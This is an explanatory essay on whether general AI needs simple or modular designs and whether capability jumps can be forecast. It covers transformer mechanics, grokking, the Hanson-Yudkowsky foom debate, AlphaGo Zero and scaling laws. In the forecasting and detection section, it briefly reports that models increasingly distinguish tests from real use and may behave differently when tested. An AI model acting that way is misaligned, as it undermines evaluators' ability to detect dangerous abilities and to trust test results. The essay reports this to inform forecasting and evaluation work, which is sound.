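# Simple or complex architectures for general AI, and whether capability jumps can be forecast

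## Simple designs, modular designs and capability jumps

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers have long disagreed about how complex its design would have to be. Some expect a simple, uniform design to be enough if it is large and trained on enough data. Others expect general AI to need many specialised parts, for memory, planning, perception and so on, which engineers will have to invent separately and then fit together. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can tell in advance that AI systems are about to become much more capable.

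Researchers have disagreed about design for nearly as long as the field has existed. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the strength of the connections between its units with experience. By the early 1970s most of the field preferred hand-written rules. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections, for instance, and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then statements, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. Rosenblatt's approach has done better since. Every large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of enormous numbers of units much like his, as the news outlet Transformer recounts in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

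### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, weighs them by the strength of its connections, adds them up and passes on a result. The adjustable numbers that set those strengths are the network's parameters, or weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the output is noise. Training consists of giving the network an example, measuring how wrong its output is, adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this a very large number of times. The average error is called the loss, and the total number of arithmetic operations used in training is called the training compute.

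Developers don't specify which features each layer of a neural network should detect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the early layers of an image network may learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, because those features help to reduce the error. Most leading models today use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It stacks many near-identical layers, each with an operation called attention that lets the network draw on whichever earlier parts of the text matter most at that point.

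A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives rough figures in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A network that guesses blindly has a loss of 8 bits. Once it has learned how often each letter and the space occur, the loss drops to around 5. At 3 or 4 the network spells real words, and at about 2 its sentences begin to make sense. People who predict the same kind of text reach roughly 0.7. The later improvements in loss are tiny but matter most. By Branwen's estimate, a network that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" beats one that chooses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the difference. A forecaster who knows exactly how far the loss will fall therefore still does not know what the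 network will be able to do at that loss.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the longer and more expensive stage, they train the network to predict huge amounts of text or other data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train it further on chosen examples, reward answers that people prefer, or set it problems in mathematics and programming that a computer can mark. They then test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

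### Three things that can be simple or complex

People who argue about whether AI is simple are often talking about different things. Some mean the design that engineers write down, some mean the trained network with all its parameters, and others mean the software that developers build around the network.

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives an essentially complete description of the transformer design in about 50 lines of pseudocode (a program in outline), though working code runs to thousands of lines. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has since published a small version of the whole process for building a ChatGPT-style chatbot, including training and a web page to chat on. According to *nanochat* (Willison, 2025), it has around 8,000 lines, and training a version that can just about hold a conversation costs around $100. The line count excludes the large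 software library the program relies on, and companies that train across thousands of chips face engineering problems that don't arise in Karpathy's program. Even so, very little of his code is specific to subjects such as grammar, geography or chess.

How such a design works after training is a separate question, and a toy case illustrates it best. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 50 makes 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, tested it on the rest, and then analyzed its parameters to find out how it got its answers.

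It used trigonometry. The network turns each number into an angle, so that a becomes wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two inputs by a rule familiar from school:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

The network adds two numbers by adding two rotations. A full turn ends where it began, so the sum wraps around at 113 automatically. For every candidate answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. On one circle, some wrong answers score nearly as well as the right one, so the network uses five circles at once, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the scores. The waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted those five frequencies, but improved slightly when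 they deleted the others instead.

The network learned to use circles and cosines from training examples; no one had designed them in. The same simple design learns a different method when the task changes. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier analyses had found a dense mix of frequencies in such networks and concluded that their method was of a different, less interpretable kind. The mix disappears under a mathematical transform suited to multiplication, so some of the apparent complexity had come from the analysts' choice of tool. The network converts each number to a discrete logarithm, the equivalent of an ordinary logarithm in modular arithmetic, which reduces multiplication to addition.

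The complexity of a large model probably won't all disappear in this way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares training to evolution, since both are simple processes that seem to produce intricate mechanisms. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude that hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers deleted the contents of this "workspace", Claude still wrote fluently and retrieved facts from a passage about as well as before, but its score on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, but after the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Anthropic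 likens the workspace to a theory of the human brain, but this is the company's interpretation of its own product, and others may interpret it differently. The results of the deletions and swaps are harder to explain away, and they suggest a division of labour that, by Anthropic's account, its engineers did not design.

Intelligence may need complicated machinery even if a simple design is enough to produce it. The two camps disagree about whether engineers or the training process must supply the complexity.

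Whether current AI is modular also depends on whether the claim is about the model or the product built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Developers also add software, usually called scaffolding or a harness, that gives a model memory and tools and lets it work through a long task in steps. The product has separate parts with separate functions, while the network inside it is one layer repeated many times.

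### Four kinds of jump

A capability jump is a gain much larger than we would expect from the earlier trend on the same measure. The term covers at least four kinds of event, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

A jump can happen within a single training run. The small network that adds modulo 113 soon got every training example right but kept failing the test examples for thousands of passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew what method the network ended up with, they could trace its growth, which was gradual. The network first memorised the training examples, then developed the trigonometric method alongside the memorised answers. The test score shot up only during the last stage, when a standard pressure towards smaller parameters removed the memorised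 material. This is one small network on one artificial task, and the effect vanished when the researchers took away that pressure, so the result doesn't show that large models learn everything this way.

Capabilities can also jump between a small model and a larger one of the same general design. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training, to a degree that surprised most observers, even though its loss had fallen about as OpenAI's researchers had forecast. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen writes that he knows of nobody who predicted, with numbers, that this ability would arrive at that size. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-3 also learned from far more text. Researchers also still dispute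 whether such abilities appear suddenly or only look sudden under certain scoring methods.

The public notices the difference between one released model and the next. Size, data, post-training, the harness, and the amount of computing the model does before it answers may all change at once between releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. The reasoning systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 are part of this trend. Capability can therefore jump between releases without any change of architecture. A company that releases one model a year will also show bigger jumps than a company that releases one a month, even if both make progress at the same rate.

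The last kind is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The same survey, which covers evidence published before December 2025, cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, or slightly more than triples each year. If the doubling time halved, complexity would grow nearly elevenfold each year. Even then, no single release would necessarily stand out, and an observer would want to see several before concluding that the trend had changed. According to the survey, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, hold steady or, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically.

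### Forecasting and detection

Forecasting an ability means predicting, before any model has it, that it will appear and roughly when or at what scale. Detecting an ability means finding it in a model that already has it, before people use it or are harmed by it. Forecasters work from smaller models, past trends and judgement, whereas detection needs good tests and access to the model itself. Success at one may make up for failure at the other. For example, a government that could not foresee a dangerous skill might still be safe if testers reliably caught it in time.

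The earliest moment for a warning is before training, when a developer can still change the plan cheaply. During training, developers can test partly trained copies of the network or look inside it for precursors, measurable changes that come before the ability. Nanda and colleagues found two in their toy network: its error when they kept only the five key frequencies, and its error when they removed just those five. Both changed steadily before the test score did. But the researchers could define these measures only because they had already analyzed a fully trained network that had the ability, which isn't possible for an ability that no model has yet shown.

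Abilities should be easier to detect after training, when they already exist, but testers still miss some. Branwen remarked that GPT-3's scores on several standard benchmarks would not have led a reader to expect the range of things people soon got it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. More often, a model does well on the benchmark and worse in an office. But tests can also understate what a model can do. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and testers may miss a dangerous ability if a model behaves differently during testing.

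The remaining moment is after release, when users try things that no tester thought of and other developers build new harnesses around the model. A company can withdraw or restrict a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose parameters the public has downloaded. Companies also sometimes use models internally before releasing them, and outsiders see little of this use.

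### Why the two questions are linked

If general AI needs many separate parts, somebody has to invent each of them. Each part can be published, tested and compared with last year's version, so an attentive outsider could follow progress part by part and see roughly how much was missing. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen, an unsympathetic outsider, attributed a similar view to the laboratory DeepMind in 2020: researchers would reproduce the brain module by module, "with little risk or surprise until the final assembly". He contrasted this with the bet he saw OpenAI making, that one scalable design, trained at ever greater size, would develop sophisticated behaviour on its own. If that bet is right, many abilities may improve together, including some that nobody was working on, and the pace depends heavily on how much computing power somebody is willing to buy. Much of a well-known debate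 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was about which of these views is correct.

Whether a design is simple or modular does not settle whether its capabilities will jump. Modules that do little on their own might do a great deal once joined, so modular development could produce a jump at that point, which is where Branwen's phrase allows for one. A uniform design could improve smoothly and predictably as long as its developers enlarge it in small steps.

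In a middle case, scaled-up networks supply most of what general AI needs, but something is still missing. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says that scaling language models will not by itself reach human level. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" remain to be found at roughly 50%, as Transformer reports. This case may be the hardest to forecast. If dozens of parts remained to be built, observers could track progress by counting the finished ones, but they can't do that with a single missing idea. A laboratory that found the idea could also try it at once on the large networks and computers that already exist.

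## The argument that general AI must be complex and therefore slow

The best-known version of this argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson. He developed it in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who at the time hoped to build a self-improving AI. The two debated in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains the posts and a transcript of that debate.

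Yudkowsky and Hanson used "foom" to mean an AI rapidly improving itself until it is far more capable than anything else in the world. Yudkowsky thought this was likely at some point, and expected it to take weeks or hours. Hanson gave it a small but real chance. He doubted it mostly because of his view of what broad ability consists of.

### Many tools from many firms

Put as a series of premises, Hanson's argument runs roughly as follows:

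1. A system that can do most kinds of work gets its ability from a great many tools, each good for a limited range of tasks, and from a large stock of accumulated knowledge.
2. Many people in many firms develop those tools and that knowledge, and they buy, copy and build on one another's work.
3. Single innovations that improve a great many tasks at once are rare. Most progress is the sum of small improvements.
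4. So no one design should bring a sudden gain across the board, and no one team should get far ahead of everybody else.

Early in the debate, Hanson brought up Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools, and in 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If a few deep insights were enough for a small team to get far ahead of the rest of the world, this team should have had a good chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

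Hanson supports the claim that large innovations are rare with evidence that progress is usually steady. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies AI forecasting, he said that the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations in any academic field, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. He has also compared firms with nations. One clever idea can transform a firm's washing machine, but a national economy averages over thousands of products and grows much more steadily. An AI that could do nearly all human work would be as broad as an economy, so Hanson expects it to improve like one. For example, if its usefulness depended equally on a hundred components, doubling the quality of one would add only about 1% to the total.

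On this view, AI will take a long time because there is so much to build. In the 2019 interview, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

The arithmetic works only if the components improve separately. Yudkowsky believed that one of them, the basic design of a mind, can produce or improve the other ninety-nine.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. A few million years of separate evolution produced an enormous difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees, in many fields at once. Natural selection never rewarded skill at chemistry or programming, yet humans acquired both. His 2008 post *Surprised by Brains* is an imaginary conversation between two observers who have watched the whole history of life but have never seen intelligence. One predicts that hominids, the human branch of the apes, will design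 whole complex machines within centuries. The other makes the plausible but badly mistaken objection that chimpanzees share 95% of the hominids' genome, so they should be about 95% as good at whatever hominids turn out to do.

Yudkowsky listed several possible reasons but did not claim to know which was right. One was a threshold at which a single missing part makes the difference between walking and flying, and he thought AI could cross a similar threshold. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that checks both men's predictions against the next fifteen years or so, he guessed at various points that about ten deep insights separated the AI of the time from human level, or perhaps only one or two important ones.

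Hanson replied that culture explains the gap. Once human ancestors had language, they could collect knowledge and pass it on, and he regarded this as a one-time gain. In the 2011 debate he imagined giving a few people a better brain design and leaving them alone in a forest. He said the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much accumulated knowledge. In his view, chimpanzees got nothing out of the human breakthrough because useful genes can't cross from one species to another. But people imitate and talk to each other, so whoever first has a good idea keeps only part of the advantage. He asked Yudkowsky what would stop innovations from spreading among AIs in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that the improvements that mattered would be changes to the AI's own mind, and that people could not simply install a better cortex and keep up.

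Both accounts require some change in the brain, since chimpanzees do not accumulate culture on anything near the human scale. The two men disagreed about how large the change was. By 2019 Hanson read the research as showing that several modest improvements had been enough, though he said evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him.

But even if Hanson is right about culture, AI could still develop quickly. Humans took thousands of years to build up their knowledge because they had to discover it. A machine that could absorb what people already know would have that knowledge much sooner. So Hanson also needed to show that it is hard to get knowledge into a machine. In 2008, the most serious attempt to put it there was a project called Cyc.

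### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began building Cyc in 1984. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, he said that computers were "idiot savants" because they lacked the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share. His team set out to write that knowledge down by hand. In Cyc, the fact that Bob is an engineer is a link between an entry for Bob and an entry for engineers, and a separate program uses the rules of logic to draw conclusions from many such links. The company behind Cyc now claims that it contains 25 million of these basic statements. Lenat hoped that the system would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself.

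Hanson found this plausible. He took from Lenat's earlier work the lesson that researchers overrate architecture and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing, and proposed testing this by replacing every English word in the system with a random string of symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play just as well, since its skill does not depend on the names of the pieces. Cyc might still be able to count, but to Yudkowsky its statements about engineers were only strings that English speakers happened to find meaningful.

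Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. According to the retrospective, it still has customers, who value being able to audit its reasoning, but machine learning has overtaken it at nearly everything. Hanson had also expected machines to use Cyc's tidy database well before they could use ordinary human writing, and the opposite happened. By 2011 he conceded that Cyc might contain too little information or hold it in the wrong form. His broader claim, that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge from somewhere, did not depend on people entering it by hand.

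### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a program that set the two men arguing again. Its predecessors had already made history at Go, a board game that had long resisted computers. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion in 2015 and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. To build the new one, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind took parts out. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the differences:

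| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Moves by human experts, then games against itself | Games against itself only |
| Input | The stones, plus features designed by hand | The stones, including recent positions |
| Neural networks | One to suggest moves, another to judge positions | One that does both |
| Looking ahead | Search, plus quick simulated games to the finish | Search only |
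| Training time | Several months | About three days |
| Specialised chips during play | 48 | 4 |

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. In each position its network produces a set of move probabilities, p, and an estimate, v, of who will win. The program then explores 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds and usually yields better move probabilities, π. When the game ends there is a winner, z, recorded as +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

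(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win, and the second is large when its suggested moves differ from those the search preferred. The last term discourages large parameters. Each improvement in the network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

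Another of their experiments compared separate parts with one uniform design. The team trained four networks on the same set of games. Two had separate parts for choosing moves and judging positions, and two combined the jobs. Within each pair, one used AlphaGo Lee's older type of layer and the other used residual layers, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Residual layers improved play by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two jobs added roughly another 600. Elo measures relative playing strength, and a 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at judging positions. Silver and colleagues attribute the gain from combining the jobs partly to efficiency but mostly to the shared representation of the board, which served both purposes.

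AlphaGo Zero still contained some knowledge of Go. Its designers gave it the rules, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. Removing human knowledge also does not explain most of its improvement over AlphaGo Lee. An intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, had the new network and training method but kept the human games and hand-made features. In a tournament of the finished programs, AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, Master 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, 5,185. Master therefore achieved most of the gain while still using human knowledge, although the tournament was not a controlled comparison. Silver and Hassabis (2017) also give the main credit to the new algorithm in DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*.

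Yudkowsky argued that the result supported his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He wrote that centuries of human Go knowledge were supposed to be the kind of thing that keeps AI from advancing quickly, but DeepMind had discarded all of it and built a stronger player. He also argued that Hanson's view implied a single laboratory would need components from a market of suppliers, yet this program was simple. And in two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate its own experience, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

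Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He had claimed that such tools would not be enough, not that they would stop appearing. Programmers, he argued, solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools and spend most of their effort managing the complication. He thought the best evidence about how complex a broadly capable system must be would come from broadly capable systems, and a Go program is not one. In 2019 he allowed that AlphaGo was a larger advance than usual, but he thought it was in line with others from the past 70 years of computing.

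Hanson's point about breadth is a good one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's follow-up, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The program reached superhuman play within 24 hours, starting from the rules alone, but these games also have fixed rules and no hidden information. Hanson's description of AlphaGo Zero as one more tool is less convincing, because earlier Go programs were the complicated combinations he had in mind, and AlphaGo Zero replaced several of their parts. But DeepMind had borrowed the residual network from other researchers' work on image recognition, which fits Hanson's picture of shared innovation.

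### "The Bitter Lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that simple methods have repeatedly replaced complicated ones in AI, which would make AlphaGo Zero part of a pattern rather than a single success. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), gives four main cases from 70 years of AI research.

Chess researchers spent years trying to put human understanding of the game into their programs, but the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search with special hardware. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did far more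 computation won, and deep learning later used even more computation and even less built-in knowledge. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but have since replaced these with networks that learn their own features.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but it tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to use more computation later. Search and learning are the methods that keep improving as computation grows.

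Sutton calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex", so he says programmers should stop trying to write them in and should instead build methods that can discover the complexity. He does not claim that design is irrelevant, since by his own account modern vision networks keep convolution, an operation that looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. He does not object to learning from human examples, and he makes no prediction about sudden jumps or about when general AI will arrive. His evidence is limited to a few cases that he selected himself, in fields much narrower than human work as a whole.

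"The Bitter Lesson" counts against both Hanson's expectation that people would have to assemble intelligence from many specialised tools and Yudkowsky's expectation that progress would come mainly from insight. In the debate, Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. Hanson came close to Sutton's own explanation when he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

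### How the arguments fared with language models

Language models are a better test than Go of Hanson's premise that general AI needs many specialised tools, because they are useful in so many different fields. GPT-3 was mostly one large transformer, with fewer distinct parts than the first AlphaGo, and OpenAI's engineers did not build a separate tool for each subject it could handle. The success of this simple learning design counts strongly against the premise.

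His premise about accumulated knowledge has held up much better. Developers train these models on a large fraction of everything people have written, and they choose the mixture carefully. According to the retrospective, Google's 2023 paper on the language model PaLM 2 credits 18 people with work on the data, more than it credits with the architecture. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game that is messier than Go and hides much from the players, also started by learning from human games. More recently, developers have relied heavily on training with problems that a computer can mark, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, but they usually do this with networks that have already learned from human text.

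The step from "complex" to "slow" was wrong. Hanson expected the amount of human knowledge to hold machines back. Once researchers had a design that could learn from ordinary text, that knowledge sped up progress, because people had already written much of it down and a network could learn a good part of it in months. The argument is stronger for things that people know but rarely write down, such as how to run a large research team.

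*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight lead overall. Yudkowsky wins on Cyc and on whether AI would arrive before scanned copies of human brains, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first. Hanson wins on computing power, since the amount used in training doubled about every six months in the 2010s. He also wins on how widely AI improvements would be shared. Because the AI designs of 2008 were incompatible, Yudkowsky concluded that an improvement to one would seldom help another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as cars and computers had, and most of the field now uses the transformer. Google invented the transformer but did not keep the advantage to itself, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

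The retrospective does not settle how much human knowledge matters, or whether anyone in the debate had really predicted that simple designs would generalise. Readers disagreed with some of the scoring. One commenter argued that language models can't exchange what they have learned, beyond training on each other's output, and gave that point to Yudkowsky. Another gave a clear advantage to Yudkowsky on general architectures and on how soon AI would come, and to Hanson on computing power and heavy investment. The overall score depends on how much weight each prediction gets. For the question of simple or complex designs, the success of general architectures matters most, and it counts against Hanson's original argument.

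In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. In 2021 he said that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He counts this in his favour, because reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was, but it was still a forecasting error. He also recalled telling Hanson that humans design cars without having a part of the brain for car design. The retrospective reports that a search of the debate's text did not find that argument. By his own account, Yudkowsky had been arguing that complex architectures would generalise across many fields, and GPT-3 generalised more than that with a simpler one. So in 2008 neither man was predicting that a design as simple as the transformer would get this far.

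## How scaling a simple network produces broad ability

Language models built on the transformer do the same thing with every passage: they estimate how likely each possible next word is.

### How a transformer processes a passage

To process the words "Ana put the soup in the freezer, and by morning it had", a program first cuts them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a long list of numbers from a table and adds information about the token's position.

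Each layer begins with attention. From each token's list, the network computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind a token can supply, and the value is the information itself. The network compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. It then takes a weighted sum of their values, as *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) describes, with the most weight on the best matches. For the token at position i,

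output(i) = w(i,1)v(1) + w(i,2)v(2) + … + w(i,i)v(i)

Here v(j) is the value at position j. The weight w(i,j) is proportional to e^(q(i)·k(j)/√d), where q(i) is the query, k(j) is the key and d is the number of entries in each. The weights add up to 1. At "it", a trained network might put most of the weight on "soup", and the list for "it" would then carry information about soup, even though no programmer wrote a rule about pronouns.

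Each layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and adds the combined result to the token's list. A small ordinary network then processes each token's list separately and adds its result to that list. The next layer repeats both steps with its own parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical mid-sized model with 6.8 billion parameters, 40 layers, 28 heads per layer and 3,584 numbers for each token.

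After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Frozen" might get 60%. The program picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the calculation again.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), with one stack of layers to process a sentence and another to generate its translation. The GPT models use only the second stack. Older recurrent networks processed text one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before, as *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains. A transformer can process every position in a passage at once during training, so it makes much better use of many chips.

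### What next-word prediction rewards

During training, the program compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token a probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 2.3 for 10% and 4.6 for 1%. The loss is the average penalty over all tokens, measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

A bad guess is penalized in the same way whatever kind of knowledge would have improved it. A network that has learned some grammar will give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Completing "The capital of Mongolia is" calls for a fact, and completing "Three boxes hold 12 pencils each, so together they hold" calls for multiplication.

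A network could get some of these right by memorising sentences. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argues that memorising works well early in training and then falls behind. A list of memorised sums is small at first, but no list can cover all the arithmetic in a large part of the internet. At some point, a general method of adding becomes a more compact way to reduce the error. The small network that learned to add on a clock face similarly switched from memorising to a general method.

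The same reasoning applies to consistency over long stretches of text. A weak model may write that a man in a story is alive and, ten sentences later, that he is dead. Branwen estimates that such mistakes add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss, but a network can't remove them without keeping track of what has happened in the story.

This argument establishes what a perfect predictor would need, but not that training will produce it. Branwen admits he never found it convincing on its own. Learning to reason this way might have required more text than exists or networks far too large to build, or the network might have kept absorbing surface facts forever.

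Another objection appears in Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?*, a debate between two invented characters written about eight months after GPT-4 came out. The believer says that the shortest way to store a physics textbook is to understand the physics. The sceptic answers that the training process did the compressing and the network is only its product. He argues that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that a person who is merely taught the theory becomes no more intelligent. A trained network learning something new by itself would be evidence against the sceptic's view.

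### The scaling hypothesis and GPT-3

Branwen calls OpenAI's bet on one scalable design the strong scaling hypothesis. He expects sophisticated behaviour to appear in a large network with enough varied data because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. Small networks and narrow data allow shortcuts to succeed, so on this view many failures that seem to call for a cleverer design are actually caused by too little scale.

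He compares this with the human brain, which he says looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. Patel cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that mass. Among rodents, larger brains add far fewer neurons for the same increase in size. If size explains much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, Yudkowsky was right that the brain mattered, but the change in design may have been small. Neuron counts are weak evidence about design, though, because we can infer little from them about how the neurons are connected.

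The main early evidence for the hypothesis was GPT-3's ability to learn new tasks from a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly lacked, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion among researchers, describes the two models as functionally similar. GPT-3 had a larger network and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2.

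Training on next-word prediction plausibly explains the new ability. Web pages contain many lists, tables and sets of exercises. A network that works out the pattern from the first few entries will predict the rest better, whether or not it has seen that pattern before. After the network has trained on enough such pages, a user can type three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word, and get its translation. The network's parameters don't change while it does this, so it is learning within a single passage, which partly answers Patel's sceptic.

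OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), compares models of different sizes. Average scores across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with size when the prompt contained no examples, and faster when it contained some. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several, but it did badly on some other tasks even with examples.

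The comparison supports the idea that scale can produce an ability nobody designed. But the models it compares are too early in the series, and its tests too limited, to show that scale alone leads to general AI.

### A formula for the loss

The loss itself follows a fairly simple pattern. Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

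L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what somebody will write next.
- A and a determine how much error comes from the limited size of the network, and how quickly it shrinks as the network grows.
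- B and b do the same for the limited amount of training data.

Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla, a model they built to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28
= 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes roughly 6ND operations, with two per parameter per token to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. Making both the network and the data ten times larger therefore raises the compute a hundredfold, from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The size term falls to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, for a loss of about 1.81.

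A hundred times the compute reduces the total loss by only 6%, but it halves the part that training can remove. These losses can also be converted to probabilities. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 14% on the correct token, and 1.81 to about 16%. At the floor of 1.69, it would be 18%.

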